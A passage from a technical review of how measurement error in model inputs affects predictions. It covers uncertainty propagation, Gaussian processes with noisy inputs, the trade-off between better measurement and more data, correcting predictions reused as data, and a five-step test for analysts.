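### Three ways to propagate

Linear approximation replaces f with its tangent at the centre of the input distribution. The prediction is f at that point, and its variance is the input variance multiplied by the squared slope. With several inputs, the prediction's variance is JΣJᵀ, where J contains the slopes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs.

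Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo, draws many possible true inputs, runs the model on each and collects the results.

Layer-by-layer propagation, or moment matching, treats the inputs to each layer of a neural network as normally distributed. It calculates the means and covariances of the layer's outputs, then uses them as the means and covariances of the next layer's inputs.

The earlier example with a sudden jump shows how the methods differ. The correct probability for a reading of 0.5 is 72%.

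| Method | Predicted probability | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation | 100% | One run of the model, plus its slopes | Bends and steps within the range of the error |
| Random sampling, 10,000 draws | 72%, give or take half a point | One run per draw | Slow, and rare outcomes need many draws |
| Layer by layer | 72% | One run, with a covariance matrix for every layer | Distributions between layers that are far from normal |

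The tangent to a step is flat, so the linear approximation gives an output variance of zero. The approximation can also overstate the variance. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a network that computes the sine of its input. If the input has a variance of 4, the linear approximation gives an output variance of 4, when the true variance is 0.5. But where the model is nearly straight over the range of the error, the approximation is accurate, and few methods are faster.

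Layer-by-layer calculations used to rely on shortcuts, such as ignoring the correlations between a layer's units. In Kuang and Lin's example of how this can fail, 100 units all copy the same input and the network averages them. The output varies as much as the input does, but a calculation that treats the units as independent makes the variance 100 times too small.

Kuang and Lin derive exact formulas for a layer's means and covariances, including for the widely used ReLU and GeLU units. They compared the output distributions with those from extensive sampling on 36 random networks. For inputs with a large variance, the linear approximation's discrepancy was typically 340 times their method's. They prove that, for smooth units, halving a small input variance cuts their method's error to about a quarter, while the linear approximation's error generally halves.

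The formulas are exact for one hidden layer, but in deeper networks assuming normality can produce errors. Suppose a hidden unit outputs either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit switches on only when its input exceeds 3. The second unit never switches on, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a 2.3% probability that it does. The method also can't handle attention, the central component of transformers, and Kuang and Lin didn't test it on large problems.

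Linear approximation may work better in some deep networks than these examples suggest. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) compared it with 100,000 random samples for networks of leaky ReLU units, whose response consists of two straight lines, and the results suggest that the approximation is most effective for deep networks.

### Combining input error with doubt about the model

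A prediction can be wrong because of error in the inputs or because the model itself is wrong. *Unified Uncertainties* (Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich, 2024) describes an early two-stage method that accounts for both. The first stage runs several versions of a network to measure how much they disagree, and the second propagates the input error through them. With 20 versions, linear propagation needs about 20 runs per prediction, while sampling with 100 draws per version needs 2,000.

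Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues tried both sampling and linear propagation on a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons of points. As the input error grew, sampling blurred the boundary between the classes, while linear propagation kept it sharp. They see the sharp boundary as an advantage of linear propagation, although they concede that its output did not reflect the growing input uncertainty. The blurred boundary is probably better, because when a reading could easily belong to either class, the predicted probability of each class should move towards 50%.

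They also argue that input uncertainty becomes "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, when it passes through a model. Only better measurement reduces the information loss from uncertain inputs, although researchers often assume that more training data will reduce epistemic uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues argue that what counts as reducible uncertainty depends on the data and the model, and that the usual division into reducible and irreducible uncertainty is too simple.

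### Gaussian processes with noisy inputs

A Gaussian process predicts an outcome from the outcomes of similar training cases and gives an interval with each prediction. The standard version treats inputs as exact, but researchers have extended it to uncertain inputs since at least 2002, often by averaging over the possible true values.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty*, instead describe every input as a distribution and measure similarity by the Wasserstein distance between distributions. For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, one version of the squared distance is

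(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

This is the ordinary squared distance between two points with coordinates m and s, so in this case the new method is the same as giving an ordinary Gaussian process the error size as an extra input. If all records have the same error, the second term is zero and the method reduces to an ordinary Gaussian process, as Luo and colleagues note.

In one simulation, each input was a set of noisy readings, and the measurement error increased with the input's value. An ordinary Gaussian process that used the average of each set had a typical prediction error of 0.309, and its 90% intervals were much too narrow, containing only 65% of the outcomes. The Wasserstein versions predicted hardly any better, with an error of about 0.30, but their intervals contained 97% of the outcomes, which made them somewhat too wide.

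The results were different for a particle accelerator, where the models predicted beam quality from the strengths of five magnets. An older method, which averages over uncertain inputs, had an error of 0.134, compared with 0.219 for the best ordinary Gaussian process and at least 0.280 for the Wasserstein versions. But the older method's lead over the ordinary process was just as large when the assumed error in the magnets was ten times smaller (0.129 against 0.218), so its advantage probably has little to do with input error. The error in the magnets is also closer to Berkson error than to classical error, because their actual strengths scatter around the setting the operator chose.

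Sometimes better estimates of the training inputs arrive after training, for instance when a mobile sensor's past locations are corrected. Qureshi, Ogri and colleagues (2025), in *A Taylor Series Approach to Correction of Input Errors in Gaussian Process*, update the trained model with a second-order approximation instead of refitting it. In two simulation studies, this improved the predictions and their uncertainty estimates.

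### Counting the error twice

Luo and colleagues prove that intervals that allow only for outcome noise are too narrow. In the running example, a 90% interval around the naive prediction would contain 49% of outcomes if it used only the outcome noise of 0.25. An analyst might conclude that every model needs extra input noise.

Propagating input noise through a naive model is usually a mistake, because the model's residual variance already includes the effect of the measurement error. In this example, the residual variance is 1.58. Propagating an error variance of 0.5 through the naive slope of 1.33 adds 0.89, for a total of 2.47. The nominal 95% interval is then 25% too wide and contains 98.6% of outcomes. Propagating the noise is appropriate for a model of the relationship between the true input and the outcome, whose residual variance doesn't include it.

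Hernán-Caballero, Vázquez Ramió and colleagues (2026), in *J-PLUS*, estimated redshifts for 79 million astronomical objects using a network trained on brightness measurements and their errors. For each object, they ran the network on 100 perturbed versions of the measurements and drew 100 redshifts from each result. They point out that the network has already learned a smoothed relationship from noisy training data, so full-size perturbations would count the noise twice and make the results too uncertain. They therefore scaled the perturbations down until the stated probabilities matched the observed errors.

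This repair is practical, but the scaling factor has no clear meaning. A network that had learned the full distribution of redshifts for given measurements and errors would need no perturbations. The noise that remains after scaling probably compensates for other overconfidence in the network. On test galaxies, the probabilities were realistic where the network was most confident and slightly too confident in the middle of the range.

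### A drug-discovery example

*Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models* (Lazic and Williams, 2021) compares error in the training data with error in a new case. Lazic and Williams simulated 100 compounds, each with a laboratory assay result between 0 and 1 and a clinical outcome that indicates toxicity. The outcome rises steeply at low assay values and then levels off, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The new case is a compound with an assay result of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.06.

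To account for error in the new compound's measurement, they drew 1,000 assay values around 0.15 and made a prediction for each. To account for error in the training data, they generated five alternative training sets, fitted the model to each and averaged the predictions. An analyst can include both kinds of error by running every sampled assay value through every fitted model. The figures below are calculated from the curve that generated the data, so they leave out the small uncertainty in the fitted curve.

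| Error included | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Training data only | Slightly above 0.10 |
| New compound only | 0.14 |
| Both | Slightly above 0.14 |

The new compound's error matters more because it affects the prediction directly, whereas errors in 100 training compounds largely average out. Lazic and Williams expect training error to matter more when the errors are larger, more inputs contain them, or the model has more parameters.

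Sampling around the measured value does little harm here because the assay results are spread evenly, so true values slightly above 0.15 are about as common as those slightly below it.

Double counting is a greater risk for an analyst who copies the procedure. The calculation for the new compound assumes that the training data are exact, which they never are in real laboratories. If the training assays also had errors of 0.06, a model that ignored them would have a residual standard deviation of about 0.12. Adding the new compound's error would count that error twice and raise the figure to 0.15, when the correct figure is still 0.14. Leaving it at 0.12 would be too low, because the curve is steep at this assay value and the error matters more than average. The model can learn the right figure without sampling if its residual variance can change with the assay value, an option that Lazic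 and Williams also describe.

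## When explicit modelling repays its cost

Modelling measurement error takes money and time, and for some purposes it brings no benefit. Most corrections need repeated readings or a validation sample to estimate the size of the error. Some also need much more computing, or software that exists only for simple cases. If the assumptions about the error are wrong, the correction can do more harm than the error itself. Often the money would be better spent on measuring more precisely.

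### What each purpose gains

The table compares the naive model with an error-aware one in the running example.

| Purpose | Ignoring the error | Modelling the error | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, same blood test in training and use | Mean squared error 1.58 | 1.58 | Nothing |
| Average prediction after the error variance rises from 0.5 to 1 | 2.47 | 2.25 | Both error variances |
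| Average prediction with two analysers, error variances 0.1 and 1.9 | 2.25 | 1.74 | Which analyser took each reading, in training and in use |
| 95% intervals for single patients, same two analysers | Contain 99% of outcomes for one analyser, 90% for the other | 95% for both | The same |
| Effect of a drug that lowers the true marker level by 1 | Outcome falls by 1.33 | Falls by 2 | The error variance |
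| Effect of a programme that raises outcomes by 1 through the marker, estimated from predictions | 0.67 | 1 | The error variance |

The first row assumes a large training set and the other conditions under which ignoring the error is optimal. Real data can come close to this case, as when meBART and ordinary BART performed almost equally well on noisy medical inputs. The largest gains are in the last two rows, neither of which involves predicting outcomes from ordinary readings.

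The assumed error variance can also be wrong. Suppose a clinic hears that its laboratory may have bought a noisier analyser, with an error variance of 1 instead of 0.5. Retraining the model with matching noise lowers the mean squared error by 0.22 if the rumour is true and raises it by 0.17 if it is false. Retraining therefore lowers the expected error only if the rumour has at least a 43% chance of being true. The clinic can check the rumour cheaply by testing 50 patients twice on the current analyser. This gives an estimate of the error variance with a standard error of about 20%, which is precise enough to tell 0.5 from 1.

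### Better measurement as the alternative

No model can get below 1.58 from single readings with an error variance of 0.5, but extra readings can. With k independent readings per patient, in training and in use, the mean squared error is

0.25 + 2/(k + 0.5).

| Readings per patient | Error variance of their average | Slope the naive model learns | Mean squared error | Reduction from the last reading |
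|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.58 | |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.71 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

A second reading reduces the error more than twice as much as the correction for a noisier analyser did in the previous table. Each further reading helps less. If reducing the squared error by 0.2 units is worth the price of one blood test, it makes sense to buy a third reading but not a fourth.

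The extra readings have to be available when the model is used. If the analyst averages two readings per patient in training but the clinic takes only one, the model learns a slope of 1.60 and has a mean squared error of 1.69, worse than the 1.58 from training on single readings. If the model is instead trained on one reading and used with two, multiplying the slope by λ_use/λ_train gives the clinic the full benefit of the better measurement before it collects any new outcomes.

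A clinic can get most of the benefit of repeat testing by retesting only some patients. Suppose the aim is to treat patients whose true marker level is above average. With one reading each, 19.6% of patients get the wrong decision, and with two readings 14.8% do. Retesting only the half of patients whose first reading is closest to the average achieves about 96% of this improvement.

When a model has many inputs and few training cases, resources for better measurement could also go to recruiting more people. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, using models that predict cognitive scores and other traits from brain scans. The inputs are correlations between the activity of 419 brain regions, and a longer scan measures them more precisely. With 200 training participants and 14-minute scans, predicted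 and actual cognitive scores had a correlation of 0.33. Recruiting 3.5 times as many participants raised it to 0.45, while making the scans 4.1 times as long raised it only to 0.40.

Ooi and colleagues explain this with a formula in which the uncertainty has one part proportional to 1/N and another proportional to 1/(NT), where N is the number of participants and T is the length of each scan. Adding participants reduces both parts, but lengthening scans reduces only the second. For scans of up to about 20 minutes, the second part dominates, so the two are almost interchangeable.

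Accounting for the cost of recruiting and testing each participant changes the best scan length. Averaged over 108 combinations of data set, accuracy target and price, 30-minute scans reached the same accuracy as 10-minute scans for 22% less money. Scanning for too long wasted less money than scanning for too short a time, and even 50-minute scans saved 18% compared with 10-minute scans. These figures assume that an hour of scanning costs $500 or $1,000 and that each participant adds $500 or $1,000. In one example with a budget of $1 million, raising the cost per participant from $500 to $5,000 increased the best scan length from 34.5 to 159 minutes.

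The less reliable a measurement is, the stronger the case for repeating it. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) works out how best to spend an extra $5,000 on a survey experiment. It deals with error in outcomes rather than inputs, but the trade-off between more measures and more respondents is similar. At a reliability of 0.75, the best plan adds one measure and 400 respondents. At 0.4, it adds two measures and 300 respondents.

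The amount of noise can also affect which model to choose. In *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*, Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025) fitted 1,670 models to gene activity, protein sequences and images, and found that performance changes with the logarithm of the noise level. Models of protein sequences tolerated noise well, but models of gene activity in single cells did not. On the single-cell data, a transformer was less sensitive to noise than a variational autoencoder, another type of neural network, but the transformer's performance levelled off at a lower value.

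### Learning how much precision to buy

A clinic that starts without data knows neither the best prediction rule nor the value of more precise measurements. *Online Linear Regression with Paid Stochastic Features* (Merlis, Jang and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) analyses this problem for cases that arrive one at a time. For each case, the learner chooses a price, receives inputs whose noise depends on that price, predicts the outcome and then observes it. The loss is the squared prediction error plus a charge proportional to the price. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed combination of price and linear rule.

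Merlis and colleagues show how fast regret grows with the number of cases, T, apart from logarithmic factors in the last two rows:

| Situation | Growth of regret | Cases needed to halve the average regret per case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs | ln T | Slightly more than 2 times as many |
| Noisy inputs, error covariance known at every price | √T | 4 times as many |
| Noisy inputs, error covariance unknown | T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |

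Knowing the errors speeds up learning because every case provides information about every price. After paying for a precise reading, the learner can calculate the average loss a given rule would have had with a cheap one by adding the effect of the extra error variance. Without this knowledge, it has to try each price separately, including bad ones.

Merlis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the last two rates by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. Their worst case for known errors is an instrument whose noise suddenly disappears at a certain price. They suspect regret could grow as slowly as ln T if the noise changed smoothly with the price, as it roughly does when a clinic averages more readings.

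*Beyond Second-Order Information* (Kim, Yun and Jang, 2026) extends the problem to yes-or-no outcomes, using a clinic that pays for tests as its main example. The two rates stay the same, but the error variance no longer determines what a measurement is worth. Kim and colleagues prove that two instruments with the same error variance can lead to different losses, and that the instrument with the smaller variance can be the worse one. The logistic loss, which scores predicted probabilities, also depends on higher powers of the error, such as the fourth, and therefore on how often very large errors occur.

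To rule out such reversals, Kim and colleagues assume that a cheap reading is equivalent to an expensive one plus independent noise. Their algorithm for known errors then starts with the most expensive reading and adds simulated noise to find out how the cheaper ones would have performed. This technique, called noise augmentation, can simulate cheaper readings from expensive ones but not the reverse. The algorithm drops prices that are clearly poor value and continues with the most expensive one left. A clinic could use the same idea in a pilot study by measuring the first patients as precisely as it can afford.

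### Predictions reused as data

The case for modelling is strongest when researchers use a model's predictions as data in a later analysis, because predictions that vary too little with the true values make the estimated effects too small. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, a neural network estimates the wealth of African communities from satellite images, on an index from 0 to 100. It was trained and tested on data from about 69,000 survey locations in 30 countries. The network explains about 75% of the variation in wealth, but a location that is 10 points wealthier gets a prediction only 7.9 points higher on average.

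If predictions follow kY + m plus random noise, where Y is the true wealth, the average effect of a programme estimated from them is k times the true effect. The researchers propose two corrections that need no new survey:

1. Linear calibration estimates k by regressing predictions on true values at held-out locations, then subtracts m from each prediction and divides by k.
2. Tweedie's correction also shifts each prediction by an amount that depends on how common predictions of that size are.

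The table shows the simulation results. A slope of 1 means that estimated effects increase by the same amount as true ones. Prediction-powered inference uses newly measured outcomes, here for 10% of cases, to estimate and subtract the average prediction error.

| Method | Slope of estimated against true effects | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected predictions | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Changed training loss | 0.641 | 0.37 |
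| Prediction-powered inference | 0.985 | 0.19 |
| Linear calibration | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The result for Tweedie's correction is hard to reconcile with the printed method. The paper reports setting k to 1, which leaves only the shift, σ² times the slope of the logarithm of the predictions' density. This slope is calculated separately for treated and untreated locations, and it averages zero within each group. The shift therefore can't change the difference between the group averages, so the estimated effect should not have changed. The program probably used a different formula. Linear calibration is simpler and doesn't have this problem.

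On real aid projects, the researchers compared effects estimated from predictions with those estimated from survey data. Tweedie's correction reduced the mean absolute difference from 0.69 to 0.57 index points. Prediction-powered inference with 10% new data had a difference of 0.73. It did better than Tweedie's correction when more new data were available, but the surveys needed to collect such data cost millions of dollars.

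Linear calibration assumes that a programme changes the predictions in the same way as ordinary differences in wealth do. In the running example, regressing predictions on outcomes gives k = 0.63. A programme that raises outcomes by 1 through the marker raises the predictions by 0.67, and dividing by k gives a corrected effect of 1.06, close to the true effect of 1. But a programme that raises outcomes by 1 without affecting the marker leaves the predictions unchanged, so the corrected effect is 0. Likewise, no correction can make a satellite model detect wealth that has no visible sign.

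Predictions can also serve as inputs to the later analysis, for example when a language model rates the tone of speeches and a political scientist relates the ratings to votes. The ratings then behave like any other noisy input and flatten the slope. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, correct this with an instrumental variable, a second measure that is related to the true input but not to the error in the first. With two blood tests per patient in the running example, the estimate is

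slope = cov(W₂, Y) / cov(W₂, W₁) = 2/1 = 2.

The second test's error drops out of both covariances, so the analyst recovers the true slope without estimating the error variance separately.

Most texts have only one rating, so Canen and Enamorado create a substitute for the second:

1. Split the texts at random into two groups.
2. For each text in the first group, find the most similar text in the second.
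3. Use the rating of the similar text as the second measure.

Tests of the method used simulated documents with a true slope of −2. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated slope.

| Noise in the ratings | Documents | Uncorrected | Split-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Low | 50,000 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 20,000 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Medium, with errors shared by all documents | 20,000 | 1.01 | 0.92 |

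Adding documents hardly improves the uncorrected estimate but keeps improving the corrected one. With little noise and only 5,000 documents, the correction makes the estimate worse overall, because matching increases its variance. The method's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that it loses most of its benefit when the ratings of similar texts share an error, because the second measure is then correlated with the error in the first.

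Canen and Enamorado also reanalysed two published studies. In German state parliaments, speeches on topics more typical of women received less applause, and the correction made this relationship 38% stronger. The increase was 33% for interruptions but only about 2% for reactions of any kind. In the second study, Chinese firms that faced more political risk increased their spending on poverty relief more after a government campaign began in 2015. The correction raised this estimate by 31% to 37%, depending on the control variables. However, the correction used only half of the data. With all control variables, the estimate rose from 0.016 to 0.021 with a standard error of 0.007, so the increase could easily be chance.

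In both reanalyses, one trained model rated the texts in both groups. Such a model probably makes similar mistakes on similar texts, and the method can't remove this shared error. Canen and Enamorado say their assumption may fail in this case. The correction is more convincing when the two ratings come from different models or from separate human coders.

### Showing the uncertainty to users

A precise account of the uncertainty is worthwhile only if it helps someone make better decisions. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) tested this with 131 online participants, who accepted or rejected wines with the help of a model that scored quality from five chemical measurements. Two of the measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint, had random error with a standard deviation half that of the values themselves. Each participant judged 15 wines with each of two versions of the system.

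All versions displayed the uncertainty of the measurements and of the total score. The explanations also gave each measurement's contribution to the score. In the "show" version, each contribution had a margin of error. In the "suppress" version, the explanation gave less weight to the uncertain measurements and more to the others.

| Explanation | Correct decisions out of 15 | Seconds per wine |
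|---|---|---|
| Contributions only | 12.6 | 15.3 |
| Contributions with margins of error | 12.0 | 18.3 |
| Uncertain contributions suppressed | 13.9 | No significant difference from the first row |

Participants who were shown the margins of error took 20% longer and didn't make better decisions. Suppressing the uncertain contributions led to more correct decisions and greater trust in the system. But Wang and colleagues had chosen only wines for which the system was right, so a participant who always followed it would have scored 15 out of 15, and anything that increased trust in the system would have raised scores. The study therefore can't show whether suppression helps people notice when a noisy measurement has made the model's output wrong, which is the main reason to tell them about the error.

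Suppression also made participants more certain than the data justified. They rated the uncertainty of their own estimates 19% lower than did participants who saw ordinary explanations, although the measurements were just as noisy. One interviewed participant believed that suppression would eliminate measurement uncertainty.

These results suggest that dividing the uncertainty among the inputs adds little for laypeople in a quick yes-or-no task. Doctors who can order a second blood test could make more use of the breakdown, because they would know which test to repeat. Every participant saw prediction intervals, so the results are not evidence against showing them.

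### A test in five steps

An analyst can start with cheap checks and stop as soon as the answer is clear.

1. **Estimate λ for each important input.** Repeated readings from about 50 people in the population where the model will be used are enough for a first estimate. For a linear model with one input and classical error, the information loss is the variance that the naive model explains, multiplied by (1 − λ)/λ. In the running example, this is 2.67 × 0.5 = 1.33. If the result is small compared with the model's total error, neither modelling nor better measurement will improve predictions much. If it is large, compare it with the price of a second reading before considering a more complicated model.

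2. **Compare the error in training and in use.** Check the instrument, the number of readings and the spread of true values. If all three match and the aim is average prediction, start with the naive model. If the aim is to learn the true relationship, to reuse predictions as data or to use readings of differing precision, an error model is likely to be necessary even when the conditions match.

3. **Simulate the measurements expected in use.** Add only the difference between the new error and the old one. If the literature has no figures for the new measurement, Luijken and colleagues suggest a small study that measures the same people both ways. It's also worth checking ordinary calibration first. Their diabetes model initially predicted about twice as many cases as occurred in the test population, a larger problem than the worst effect of self-reported weight and height.

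4. **Compare naive, augmented and error-aware models on inputs as they will really arrive.** The test set has to be large enough. In the running example with an error variance of 1, the slopes of 1.33 and 1.00 differ by 0.22 in mean squared error, and it takes about 170 test patients for this difference to reach twice its standard error. Smaller differences need many more.

5. **Model further only if the difference would change a decision.** Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose predicted outcome is above average. The slopes of 1.33 and 1.00 then lead to the same decision for every patient, because both predictions are above average whenever the reading is. If the doctor instead treats patients whose prediction is at least 2 above the average, the naive model selects 14.4% of patients and the better one 7.9%. The extra 6.5% would receive a treatment that their expected outcome doesn't justify.
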